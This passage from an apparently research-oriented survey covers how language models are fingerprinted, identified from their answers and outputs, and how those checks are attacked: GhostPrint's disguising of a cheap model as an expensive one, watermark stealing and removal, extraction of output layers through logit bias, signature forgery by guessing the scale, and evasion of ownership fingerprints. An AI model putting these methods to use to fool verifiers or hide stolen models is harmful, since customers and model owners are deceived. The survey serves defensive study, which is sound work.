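### Choosing inputs that make models match

Some white-box fingerprints allow false claims without any change to the weights. HuRef, an early method, combines the weights with the embeddings of selected tokens, and Zhang and colleagues showed that an accuser can choose tokens that support a false accusation. They started with random sequences of tokens, then repeatedly kept the ones that made Llama 2 7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5 7B look most alike, combined them and changed them at random. After 100 rounds, the similarity rose from 28% to 95%.

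An accuser who uses REEF may only need to choose texts that favour the accusation. Zhang and colleagues gave the pair Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B a score of 0.20 on TruthfulQA but 0.68 on SST2, a collection of film reviews. The verifier can prevent both tricks by choosing the inputs. SELF, AWM and Zhu and colleagues' weight comparisons need no inputs.

Weight comparisons also block false claims that an accuser prepares before the victim's model exists. Separately trained models may make similar mistakes, but they do not have the same hidden units in the same order, so an accuser cannot predict the weights a competitor's model will reach from its random initialization.

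With HuRef, a company that keeps its weights private publishes a fingerprint and a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated the fingerprint from those weights, so it cannot substitute one from another model. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) proposes a similar proof for a fingerprint based on how a model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests. The proof verifies the calculation but not the history of the weights. A company that had added idle layers from another model could truthfully prove that the resulting fingerprint came from its own weights. The verifier would also need to know that the company was actually using these weights.

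### Which model came first

Cosine similarity, CKA and the distance between two fingerprints all give the same result if the two models are swapped. The p-value test likewise checks only whether the two sets of weights are independent, so none of these methods shows which model descends from the other.

Comparing more models does not necessarily show which one is the original. Bin Adil and Aamir note that separate fine-tuning runs change the weights in nearly perpendicular directions. Suppose two developers fine-tune a model X, one changing the weights by a distance of 3 to make A and the other by a distance of 4 to make B. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance between A and B is then about 5. But the distances would be the same if A were the original, X were made from A, and B were made from X. If fifty models all lie at similar distances around X, then X is a more plausible common ancestor.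 Researchers have used large collections of models in this way to reconstruct family trees, with added assumptions about what such trees usually look like.

Some changes lose information and so suggest which of two models came first. A compressed model stores each weight as one of a few permitted values, while its uncompressed parent has the details that rounding removed. But anyone who has only the compressed copy can add small random amounts to its weights and present the result as the original. If the amounts are small enough, the fake original will round to exactly the same weights as the compressed copy.

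A reversed claim is more dangerous than a forged fingerprint because it needs no forgery. Someone can download a competitor's open model, train it a little further, and claim that the result is an older model from which the competitor's was derived. Every test in the table should then confirm that the two models are related. The competitor's best defence is a dated hash of the weights, published no later than the model itself, or training records that show the model's earlier stages.

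### Pangu and Qwen

The July 2025 dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B shows how much the choice of fingerprint matters. HonestAGI put the two models' curves of standard deviations on a common scale and found a correlation of 0.927. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about this number for days before they saw it alongside the scores of unrelated models. Huawei denied the accusation, HonestAGI's online repository disappeared, and the dispute continued in the international press, but no neutral party could rerun the numbers.

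A curve of standard deviations has only one number for each matrix, which may have millions of weights, so two matrices can match without a single weight in common. The correlation between two curves is also close to 1 if both rise steadily with depth, even if one rises much faster. Developers who use similar settings could produce similar trends independently, which may be why unrelated models typically score 0.3 to 0.7 and not close to zero. The common average of the scaling factors inflated Ko's cosine similarity in much the same way.

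Zeng and colleagues later ran HonestAGI's method on their own 150 pairs. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected 75% of the related pairs overall and 80% of the upcycled ones, but only 30% of the models with long further training. The upcycled pairs are the relevant comparison for Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5 14B, because Pangu Pro MoE has alternative versions of some of its layers and Qwen2.5 14B does not.

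These figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 75 for a match. But with only 90 unrelated pairs, a false-alarm limit of 1% means that none of them matched, since one match would be 1.1%. The true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%, which would reduce the ratio to about 23. HonestAGI's result was therefore evidence of a connection, but far too weak to prove one. If an impartial observer had thought beforehand that there was a 5% chance of copying, a ratio of 23 would raise it to about 55%, and a ratio of 75 to about 80%.

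The correlation is also the same in both directions, so the claim that Huawei copied from Alibaba, and not the reverse, relied on Alibaba having released Qwen2.5 first. Comparing the weights themselves, with AWM or Zhu and colleagues' test for shared parts, would be much more informative than comparing curves of standard deviations. If the result were still disputed, Huawei's training records would be better evidence than another correlation.

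## 2024–2026: identifying a model by its answers

Most customers of AI services have only black-box access, so they cannot compare weights to determine which model is running. They have to rely on the model's answers, but a provider that passes off a cheap model as an expensive one controls those answers.

Since 2024, researchers have developed three main ways to identify a model from its answers. They ask questions that different models answer differently, train a classifier to recognise a model's ordinary style, or test whether two sets of answers come from the same source. All three can work well when nobody is trying to disguise the model. In 2026, researchers fine-tuned small models to pass as larger ones.

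### Chosen questions

In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) borrowed an idea from computer security, where testers identify a machine's operating system by sending it odd messages and seeing how it responds. They looked for questions that different models answer differently but that each model answers consistently, whatever hidden instructions the company running it has added.

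Asking a model for its name doesn't work well on its own. Many models have learned from the answers of other companies' models, so Phi-3-mini claims to be GPT-4 and SOLAR-10.7B claims to be GPT-3. A company can also instruct its model to give a false name. But the wrong answers are distinctive too, and "Who created you?" was one of the better questions. Harmful requests also help because models refuse them in characteristic words. The researchers chose eight questions that worked well together from about 50 candidates.

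LLMmap asks a model eight questions, converts each question and answer into a list of numbers, and uses a small neural network to name the model from those lists. The researchers trained the network on 42 models, each in 75 set-ups with different hidden instructions and sampling settings, and tested it on set-ups not used in training. It named the right model 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% with three. It did worst on Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, mostly because it confused that model with closely related ones, such as a fine-tuned version.

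A second version of LLMmap compares a model's answers with a database of stored fingerprints, so users can add new models without retraining LLMmap. It was 91% accurate for models used in its training and 81% accurate for models left out of the training.

### Ordinary style

A verifier may not need special questions. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected answers to everyday prompts from versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. Given one new answer, the classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The verifier therefore needs very little text from the suspect service once it has collected a large sample from every candidate model.

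Much of the information that identifies a model is in its choice of words. When the researchers removed the punctuation and shuffled the words in every answer, accuracy was still 88.9%. It was over 91% after another model paraphrased the answers or translated them into Chinese. But they trained new classifiers on the rewritten text, so these results don't show that the original classifier would still work if a provider paraphrased everything.

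Models from the same family are much harder to tell apart. For four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. This is a serious weakness for a customer who suspects that a provider is serving a smaller version of the model it advertises.

The classifier also can only attribute answers to models in its training data. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of that data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. This shows that Grok resembled ChatGPT more than the other available models, but it is not evidence that either developer copied the other's weights.

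Style can also pass from one model to another through training data. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT conversations, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They then fine-tuned two identical copies of Qwen2.5 7B, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the two apart 98.9% of the time. A style classifier therefore partly detects what a model was last trained on, which a forger can choose.

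### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test that needs no list of candidates. The verifier repeatedly sends the same prompts to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the advertised model. The test then compares how similar the answers are within each source and between the two sources:

distance = (average similarity within P) + (average similarity within Q) − 2 × (average similarity between P and Q).

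P and Q are the two sources, and the similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the share of positions where they have the same token. For example, suppose every answer is a single token, "yes" or "no", and P says "yes" 80% of the time and Q 60%. Two answers from P agree with probability 0.68, two from Q with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.56. The distance is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08, and it would be zero if P and Q were the same.

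Real samples never give a distance of exactly zero, so the verifier has to know how large a distance can arise by chance. The verifier can find out by pooling the answers, repeatedly splitting them at random into two groups, and recalculating the distance each time. The weight test that shuffles hidden units uses the same reasoning.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test typically detected 77.4% of cases where somebody had stored the weights at lower precision or added a watermark, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it detected every substitution of one model for another except within the Llama family, where it detected 75% of swaps between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

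In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial Llama services, run by nine companies, at a cost of less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Chance alone would account for one or two of these. Lower-precision weights or faulty software can also change a model's answers, so the result doesn't show that all eleven services were running another model. Still, some services' answers differed more from those of the published weights than a completely different model's would have.

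Passing the equality test is weaker evidence than failing it. The test assumes that the two sources are the same unless the answers show otherwise, so most substitutes will pass if a customer collects only a few answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used both LLMmap and the equality test on "shadow APIs", services that claim to provide well-known companies' models. The two methods broadly agreed, and both found discrepancies in one service's GPT-5. The paper warns against treating a pass as certification, because the test covers only the answers collected.

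### Recognising descendants

These methods mainly help customers check whether a service is running a particular model. An owner who suspects theft wants to know whether a modified model descends from theirs, and LLMmap is much worse at detecting that. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), it ranked the true parent first for only five of 22 suspect models and in the top three for 11. The area under the curve was about 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. LLMmap's original 95.3% came from a different task, recognising known versions in new set-ups.

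Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, designed prompts for finding a model's descendants. Each prompt brings the original model close to a tie between two randomly chosen words, with a slight preference for one. Descendants usually keep these preferences, whereas unrelated models should share them only by chance. The researchers tested about 700 descendants of five models and detected most of them, with a false-alarm rate close to zero. Most of those they missed had lost much of their general ability. The test works better if the service also reveals logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities of possible next tokens. A newer kind of fingerprint, the ellipse signature, depends entirely on logprobs.

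### What evasion costs

Nasery and colleagues evaded most of the ten schemes they attacked, and also measured how much the attacks damaged the models. They assumed that a thief has the stolen weights and knows how the fingerprinting method works, but doesn't know the secret prompts. The thief must also keep the model good enough for paying customers.

Six of the schemes, including Chain & Hash, plant secret prompts and answers. Models usually give a planted answer a much higher probability than an ordinary one, so the thief can suppress words only when their probability is suspiciously high. For most of the planted answers, near-total evasion lowered the average benchmark score by less than 10%, and often by less than 5%. Three other schemes use a search procedure that tends to produce prompts full of gibberish. The thief can use a small language model to detect these prompts and refuse to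 answer them, which had almost no effect on quality.

The tenth scheme, which was the hardest to evade, teaches the model to write with a statistical watermark when it answers questions on a chosen subject, such as medicine. The thief could study the watermark because it had leaked into other subjects, where about 35% of texts showed it clearly. The attack still hid it in only 65% of the owner's test queries, and quality fell by 8%.

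An owner can still catch this thief by asking several questions. Suppose each answer has a 35% chance of showing the watermark if the model is stolen and a 1% chance if it is not. If the owner asks ten questions and requires the watermark to appear in at least two answers, the test detects about 91% of stolen models and wrongly flags about 0.4% of others. This assumes that the answers are independent and that the thief cannot recognise and block questions on the chosen subject.

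Nasery and colleagues tested chat models with up to about eight billion parameters, but none that use tools or reason at length before answering.

### Why a small model can pass as a large one

Zhang and colleagues developed an attack called GhostPrint for a provider who wants to pass off a cheap model as an expensive one. The provider knows how the customer's test works and what kind of questions it uses, but not the exact questions. GhostPrint fine-tunes the cheap model on the expensive model's answers, using a low-rank adapter to keep the cost down. It can also generate several answers to each question with the cheap model and train it on the one that best passes an imitation of the test.

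The mathematics explains why this might work even though a small, cheap model cannot do everything a large, expensive one can. Let W be a weight matrix in the expensive model and W′ the corresponding matrix in the cheap one. If W has rank 3,000 and W′ has rank 2,000, then W − W′ has rank at least 1,000. A rank-16 adapter adds a matrix of rank at most 16 to W′, so it can reduce the rank of the difference by at most 16. W and the adapted W′ will therefore always give different results for some inputs.

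The customer's questions may never produce those inputs, though. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the amounts by which the inputs vary in different directions, from largest to smallest. With the best possible adapter, the average squared error is at most

‖R‖² × (λᵣ₊₁ + λᵣ₊₂ + …),

where ‖R‖ is the most that R can stretch an input of length 1. If the questions are so alike that 16 directions account for 99% of the variation, only the remaining 1% contributes to this limit for a rank-16 adapter. A weak classifier creates a similar opportunity. If it examines the outputs through a matrix whose rank is no greater than the adapter's, some adapter can make the two models look identical to it.

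These results are about a single matrix, so they are only a rough guide to whole models. Two models with different weights can give identical outputs, as the rescaled hidden unit showed, so an unavoidable difference in one matrix doesn't prove that imitation is impossible. The other two results show that a suitable adapter exists for the matrix, but not that training will find it.

### The GhostPrint experiments

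Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three pairs of models. The table shows how often each test accepted a model as the advertised one. The column for other tricks gives the best result from four methods that don't change the cheap model's weights, such as showing it sample answers from the expensive model or sending suspected test questions to that model.

| Test | Cheap model and advertised model | Cheap model, unaltered | Best of the other tricks | GhostPrint | Real advertised model |
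|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Gemma 2B as 7B | 12% | 35% | 95% | 92% |
| LLMmap | Qwen2 1.5B as 7B | 4% | 70% | 76% | 81% |
| LLMmap | Phi-3 mini as medium | 6% | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Style classifier | Gemma 2B as 7B | 7% | 23% | 59% | 99% |
| Style classifier | Qwen2 1.5B as 7B | 7% | 64% | 71% | 99% |
| Style classifier | Phi-3 mini as medium | 29% | 71% | 64% | 77% |
| Equality test | Gemma 2B as 7B | 7% | 13% | 23% | 100% |
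| Equality test | Qwen2 1.5B as 7B | 33% | 40% | 40% | 97% |
| Equality test | Phi-3 mini as medium | 43% | 50% | 60% | 97% |

For Gemma, a match on LLMmap had a likelihood ratio of about 8 before the attack (0.92/0.12) and just under 1 after it, so a match no longer helped distinguish the real model from the fake. The ratio fell from about 14 to 1.7 for the style classifier and from about 15 to 4.3 for the equality test.

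All three tests were very small. LLMmap used one question instead of the original eight. The equality test used ten answers to one prompt, compared with about 250 in the original experiments, which helps explain why an unaltered Phi-3 mini passed 43% of the time. The equality test was also run only 30 times for each model. Gemma's passes rose from two to seven, but if the trials were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in GhostPrint's favour about 7% of the time.

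Zhang and colleagues trained six GhostPrint versions for each pair and reported the best result on each test, so the three results for Gemma come from two versions. One passed LLMmap 95% of the time but the style classifier only 31% of the time. The other had the best results on the remaining two tests but passed LLMmap 19% of the time. When the researchers combined adapters for all three tests in one model, it scored 86%, 55% and 17%, so one fake can do fairly well against several tests.

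The results were very different when the cheap model came from another family. LLMmap accepted 0% of the fakes when Gemma 2B posed as Qwen2 7B, and 6% when Qwen2 1.5B posed as Gemma 7B. The equality test accepted 33% and 7%, and the style classifier accepted 95% and 97%. The classifier had learned only to tell one cheap model from one expensive model, and the obvious differences in style between families are probably easy to learn from examples. This fits the finding by Sun and colleagues that fine-tuned models take on the style of their training data.

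The models in these experiments all date from 2024, and the largest had 14 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues did not test the attack on the much larger models that providers can charge the most for. The attack also relied on knowing what kind of questions the customer would ask.

### Asking more questions

A fake that often passes on one question may still fail a longer test. The style classifier accepted 98.8% of real Gemma 7B answers and 58.5% of the fake ones. If a customer checks ten independent answers and requires the classifier to accept at least nine, the real model passes 99.4% of the time and the fake 3.8%. If the customer checks 20 answers and requires at least 18, the rates are 99.8% and 0.2%.

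The number of answers needed rises steeply as the fake improves. If the classifier accepts a share p of real answers and a share q of fake ones, the number needed to keep both kinds of error at about 1% is roughly

n ≈ 5.4 × (√(p(1 − p)) + √(q(1 − q)))² / (p − q)².

With p = 0.988, the customer needs about 12 answers if q is 0.585, about 120 if q is 0.90, and about 400 if q is 0.95. A provider can also use the fake for only some requests. If one answer in five comes from the fake and q is 0.585, the customer needs about 130 answers instead of 12.

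Extra questions help less if they all test the same thing. If the results for any two answers have a correlation of 0.1, then 100 answers provide only about as much information as nine independent ones. More questions don't help at all if p and q are equal, and they were nearly equal for Gemma in the LLMmap results. The customer would have to use a different test in that case.

The equality test also became much stronger with more data. Zhang and colleagues report that it rejected all their fine-tuned fakes with 20 answers to each of 50 prompts. However, they also report an average p-value of 0.086 for one Phi-3 fake with a large sample, which would pass. With ten answers per prompt, that fake passed more than half the time until the test used over 30 prompts. They consider 1,000 answers impractical for frequent checks. But the tests by Gao and colleagues cost less than $1, so 1,000 short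 answers at similar prices might cost about $4. Large customers could easily afford this, and small ones could share the cost.

A customer can also check whether the model is as capable as advertised. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the fine-tuned Gemma 2B solved 8.7% and the real 7B model solved 49.6%. If a customer asks 20 comparable questions and requires five correct answers, the real model should pass about 99% of the time and the fake less than 3%. The gap was smaller for the other pairs, so by the same formula the test would need about 160 questions for Qwen2 and 560 for Phi-3. The test cannot prove which model is running, but it measures the capability the customer is paying for, and a provider cannot pass it by copying style alone. The questions should be new, because a provider could train the cheap model on a public set.

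### Keeping the questions private

Hiding the exact questions is not enough to stop GhostPrint. The researchers trained the fakes on 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%, which were hidden during training. The customer would need to ask a kind of question the provider doesn't expect.

The six versions of each fake suggest that a test the forger didn't expect sometimes protects the customer. Gemma models trained on ordinary conversations passed LLMmap only 19–28% of the time, compared with 84–95% for those trained on LLMmap's own kind of question. But training for one test can also help a fake on another. The best result for Qwen2 on the style classifier came from a model trained on LLMmap's questions.

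Zhang and colleagues argue that auditors must publish their methods for others to trust the results, so a secure test must work even when the provider knows how it operates. An auditor could still publish the method and keep drawing new questions from a wide range of subjects. Pasquini and colleagues found that LLMmap can identify models from randomly chosen everyday prompts, though it needs more of them than of its special questions. A provider would struggle to distinguish such prompts from normal traffic. By contrast, when the researchers altered a model's answers to two recognisable kinds of question, LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half. Replacing those questions with other kinds restored its accuracy.

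Model owners can prepare private questions before release. *iSeal*, by Xiong, Wu and colleagues, proposes that a registration authority give the owner a secret key, which determines how an encoder scrambles chosen texts. The owner trains the model to recover the original texts. In a dispute, only a judge can send the scrambled texts to the suspect model. The method recognised all 12 models tested, despite more than ten kinds of attack. Xiong and colleagues argue that anyone with access to a model can extract its natural fingerprints and falsely claim to own it, whereas their test requires the registered encoder. But the owner must add this mark during training, and a customer who doesn't trust a provider would need the judge's help to check for it.

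### Stealing a text watermark

A forger can learn a text watermark from a model's answers in much the same way that Eve estimates a camera's fingerprint from Alice's photographs. In one widely studied kind of watermark, the secret list of favoured words changes with the context: a secret key and the last few tokens determine which next tokens are "green". In a text of L tokens, the verifier counts the green ones and calculates

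z = (green tokens − γL) / √(Lγ(1 − γ)),

where γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. If γ is 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens has about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 6. A text with 80 is almost five standard deviations above the average.

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, showed how to estimate which tokens are green without the key. The forger collects answers from the watermarked model, compares them with ordinary text, and calculates for each token

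frequency after a given context in watermarked text / frequency after the same context in ordinary text.

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the token is green in that context. Dividing by the ordinary frequency removes the normal patterns of the language, much as subtracting a denoised copy of a photograph removes the scene. Suppose a quarter of the probability belongs to green tokens, and the watermark multiplies their odds by 7.4. A token that normally follows a context 1% of the time would follow it about 2.8% of the time if it is green and 0.4% if it isn't. The forger has to see a context many times to measure that difference reliably, but can combine evidence from similar contexts.

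The forger then makes another language model favour the tokens with high ratios. For less than $50 in queries, Jovanović and colleagues could produce texts that passed as watermarked more than 80% of the time. They did not need access to the detector or to unmarked text from the victim's model. The same estimates helped them remove watermarks from long texts, raising a paraphrasing program's success rate from almost zero to over 80%. A forger who has learned a watermark's rules can therefore both imitate and remove it, although designers had hoped that watermarks that were easier to remove would be harder to forge.

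A forger's estimation errors can expose forged text, as they can expose a forged photograph in the triangle test. The forger has seen some contexts often and others rarely or never, and so is less sure which tokens are green in the rarer ones. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) found that this uncertainty leaves measurable traces, which a verifier who only calculates z would miss. The paper developed statistical tests to separate forged text from text produced with the real key.

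Later research has mostly tried to learn watermarks in order to remove them, according to *DITTO* (2025), which studies forgery instead. It uses distillation, which copies the watermark along with the rest of the model's behaviour, so the forger never has to work out which tokens are green. A match could also have an innocent explanation, because a developer who unknowingly trains on enough watermarked text from the web could end up with a model that produces the same watermark.

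## 2024–2026: a signature in output probabilities

For each token a model writes, some services also report the log probabilities (logprobs) of possible next tokens. These numbers contain a geometric trace of the model's last layer, which a verifier can use to identify the model from a single token's logprobs. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) argues that nobody can feasibly forge this trace for a large model from its outputs alone. The argument rests on the resources that known methods require, not on a proof.

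### The linear signature

A language model turns a text into a hidden state, a list of d numbers, and multiplies it by an output matrix W to get a score, or logit, for each of the v tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so log probabilities (logprobs) reveal the logits only up to a constant. Subtracting the average of the v values from each value removes this constant, and "logits" below means logits after this subtraction.

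Pythia 70M has a hidden size (d) of 512 and a vocabulary size (v) of 50,304. Its logits therefore lie in a subspace of at most 512 dimensions, and a verifier who knows the subspace can check whether an output is in it. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) found that an output from one Pythia 70M checkpoint fitted that checkpoint's subspace but not those of the checkpoints before and after it. *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Yang and Wu, 2024) proposed using this linear signature to prove ownership, where the owner keeps the last layer private as a reference.

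The linear signature is easy to forge. A forger who has d independent outputs can reconstruct the whole subspace, because every other output is a weighted sum of those d. Any weighted sum of them is a new list of logits that passes the signature check.

Forgers could get these outputs even from interfaces that showed only the five highest logprobs, because customers could also add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Let R be the model's top token. Adding a large bias B to token i lifts it into the top five, and the reported logprobs y then give the difference between the original logits z:

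zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B.

Each query reveals four tokens this way. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the method to extract the output matrices of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20. They recovered each matrix only up to an unknown change of coordinates, but that is enough to forge the linear signature. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

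### From a sphere to an ellipse

Almost all current language models have a normalisation layer just before the output matrix W. It rescales every hidden state to the same length, so the normalised states all lie on a sphere. The model then stretches each coordinate by a learned amount, adds a bias in some designs, and multiplies by W. These steps turn the sphere into an ellipse (strictly an ellipsoid, if d is more than 2).

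Suppose a model has d = 2 and four tokens, and its last layer turns the normalised state (a, b) into the logits (2a, b, −2a, −b). The third logit is always minus the first and the fourth is minus the second, which is the linear signature. Since a² + b² = 1, the logits also satisfy

(z₁/2)² + z₂² = 1,

which is an ellipse twice as wide as it is high. To check an output, the verifier reverses the last layer, here by setting a = z₁/2 and b = z₂, and measures the length of the result.

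| Output | Logits | Linear signature | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 1.2, 0.8, −1.2, −0.8 | Passes | 1 |
| Genuine | 1.6, −0.6, −1.6, 0.6 | Passes | 1 |
| Average of the two | 1.4, 0.1, −1.4, −0.1 | Passes | 0.71 |

Finlayson and colleagues tested the signature on Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and GPT OSS 20B, and on the second-to-last checkpoint of Olmo 2. Before each comparison, they moved the other models' outputs into the target model's subspace, so that the outputs could be told apart only by the ellipse. The model that produced an output was always the closest match by several orders of magnitude, even between the two Olmo checkpoints. Accidental matches therefore seem very unlikely, but the test is not evidence about forgery, because they did not try to move any output onto the ellipse.

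### The cost of fitting the ellipse

The obvious way to forge the signature is to collect outputs and work out the ellipse they lie on. An ellipse in d dimensions has d(d + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, and each output gives one linear equation. Five outputs are enough in two dimensions, but the forger needs about 8.4 million when d = 4,096.

Each output takes a number of queries proportional to d if the interface reveals only a few logprobs at a time. The forger also runs out of short prompts, and paying for longer ones adds a factor of log d, so the total query cost grows as d³ log d. Solving n equations for n unknowns takes about n³ steps, and n is about d²/2, so the computation grows as d⁶. Forging a camera fingerprint is much easier, because a rough average of a few dozen photographs is enough to pass a PRNU test.

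Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse of a one-million-parameter model with d = 64. The recovered parameters were close to the true ones, but the stretching factors were slightly too small because the normalisation layer includes a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which leaves the states just inside the sphere. They did not test whether new outputs made from the recovered ellipse would pass the check. Going from d = 64 to d = 4,096 multiplies the computation by 64⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁰. The table shows their estimates for larger models, based on OpenAI's September 2025 prices.

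| Model | Hidden size | Outputs needed | Cost of queries | Time to fit the ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 | 4 years |
| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 8.4 million | Not estimated | 254 years |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | At most 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 | Not estimated |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million, at GPT-4 Turbo prices | 16,167 years |

The times are for 64 processors and are extrapolated from fitting ellipses in 8 to 256 dimensions. Going from 256 to 4,096 dimensions multiplies the time by 17 million, and the researchers advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". The four-year estimate for babbage-002 also seems to be based on a hidden size of 2,048. With a size of 1,536, the same formula gives between eight and nine months.

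A forger with much better hardware might need far less time. For d = 4,096, the standard method of solving 8.4 million linear equations takes about 4 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and 560 terabytes of memory. The fastest supercomputers perform over 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they could in principle finish in under ten minutes. Noise makes this harder in practice. With small models, Finlayson and colleagues found that the simple method sometimes returned a surface that was not an ellipse, so they used slower algorithms that always return one. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026), the error in a recovered output layer grew in proportion to the noise in the logits. Still, a government or a large AI company may be able to do the computation for d = 4,096.

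Collecting the data could be the bigger obstacle. Collecting 8.4 million outputs of 4,096 logits each, at four logits per query, takes about 8.6 billion queries. Even at 1,000 queries a second, this would take about 100 days, giving the provider time to notice.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a new attack on the ellipse signature or a faster way to fit a language model's ellipse. Khilar explains the geometry of the existing attack and explicitly offers no new one. Known shortcuts for multiplying large matrices could reduce the exponent in the fitting time from 6 to about 5.6, and nobody has proved that it cannot fall to 4.

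### Guessing the scale

Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to forge an output without first fitting the ellipse, but could not rule one out. Their formal definition of forgery includes a verifier that answers yes or no. A forger who can query this verifier can forge an output with much less work.

In the example, the average of the two genuine outputs failed only because its length was 0.71. Dividing all four logits by 0.71 gives roughly (1.98, 0.14, −1.98, −0.14), which passes. Rescaling also works in 4,096 dimensions if the last layer has no bias. A forger who knows the linear signature can choose any list of logits in the subspace, and then lacks only the factor that scales it onto the ellipse. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the tokens, so the forger can choose which token ranks first.

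If the verifier accepts lengths within 0.1% of 1, and the forger knows the right factor to within a factor of two in either direction, about 700 guesses cover the range. With a tolerance of one part in a million, it takes about 700,000, still far fewer than the billions of queries needed to fit the ellipse. If the verifier reports the measured length, the forger can divide by it and pass on the second attempt. A bias moves the centre of the ellipse, which makes the search harder but not necessarily impossible. This method follows from the geometry, but nobody seems to have tested it on a real model.

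A verifier can defend against guessing by limiting the number of attempts, giving only yes-or-no answers and asking for many outputs, each of which a forger would have to search for separately. The verifier also has to know the model's temperature, a setting that divides the logits by a constant before the softmax. Finlayson and colleagues note that a constant temperature leaves a recognisable signature, because it changes the size of the ellipse by the same factor for every output. But if the verifier doesn't know the temperature, a single output from a model without a bias proves nothing beyond the linear signature, since any list of logits in the subspace would lie on the ellipse at some temperature.

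### Interfaces that hide the probabilities

The verifier needs the logprobs of at least d tokens to confirm a match. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that many leading interfaces reveal 20. With so few, a verifier can sometimes rule a model out but cannot confirm that it produced the output. Most customers therefore cannot use the ellipse signature to check that they are getting the model they pay for, unless the provider cooperates.

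Hiding logprobs does not fully protect the last layer either. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) recovered the output matrix of a tiny model with d = 64 just by changing the biases and observing which token the model chose. The attack took about 1.4 million token choices for 96 prompts. Like the earlier attack, it recovered the matrix up to a change of coordinates, which is enough for the linear signature but not for the ellipse.

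*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas et al., 2026) proposes a signature that requires only the order of the tokens, from most to least likely. A model can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible orders, and a verifier with the output matrix can check whether a given order is one of them. After one more training step on Pythia 70M, none of the 100 full rankings tested was still possible. The paper also proves that finding a matrix that can produce a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for all cases unless P = NP, though typical cases may be easier than the worst ones.

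The proof is also about forging the matrix. The researchers leave open whether someone can forge individual outputs, for both rankings and ellipses. Small forgeries of rankings are possible. For almost any output matrix, at least d of the v − 1 swaps of neighbouring tokens in a ranking are guaranteed to give another possible ranking. For Pythia 70M, at least 512 of 50,303 swaps work, so a random swap would pass at least about 1% of the time. Swapping two very unlikely tokens would achieve little, but a forger with access to a verifier could keep the swaps that pass and build up larger changes.

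### Who else can sign

Anyone who has the last layer can choose a hidden state of length 1, run it through the layer and get an output that passes. The ellipse signature therefore doesn't stop forgery by someone who has stolen the weights, and it doesn't protect open models, whose last layers anyone can download. A thief needs only the last layer. In Llama 3 8B, the output matrix has about 525 million weights, roughly 7% of the total. A forger could also attach a copied last layer to another model and train the two to work together. Every output of the combined model would then lie on the original model's ellipse.

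Two versions of a model also have the same signature if the developer fine-tunes only the earlier layers. But even a small change to the last layer changes the signature, so a thief can easily evade the test. Yang and Wu try to recognise such copies by measuring how much the two models' subspaces overlap, but their method relies on the linear signature, which is easy to forge.

### Replayed outputs

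A forger may be able to reuse genuine outputs instead of making new ones. The signature covers one token at a time, so somebody can save genuine logprobs from many conversations and arrange them so that the top tokens spell out a new text, and each token would pass the check. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the provider could keep a database of every output, which would be expensive, or that the verifier could use the information in logprobs about the preceding text. Other researchers have trained models to reconstruct a prompt from logprobs. If the logprobs later in a text suggest a different beginning from the one presented, somebody has probably tampered with it.

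An attack in which someone asks the model to repeat a harmful passage is harder to defend against. The outputs are then genuine and in the right order, and the signature correctly identifies the model. But the signature does not show what the user asked, so the provider would need records of the conversation to explain why the model produced the passage.

### A shared secret

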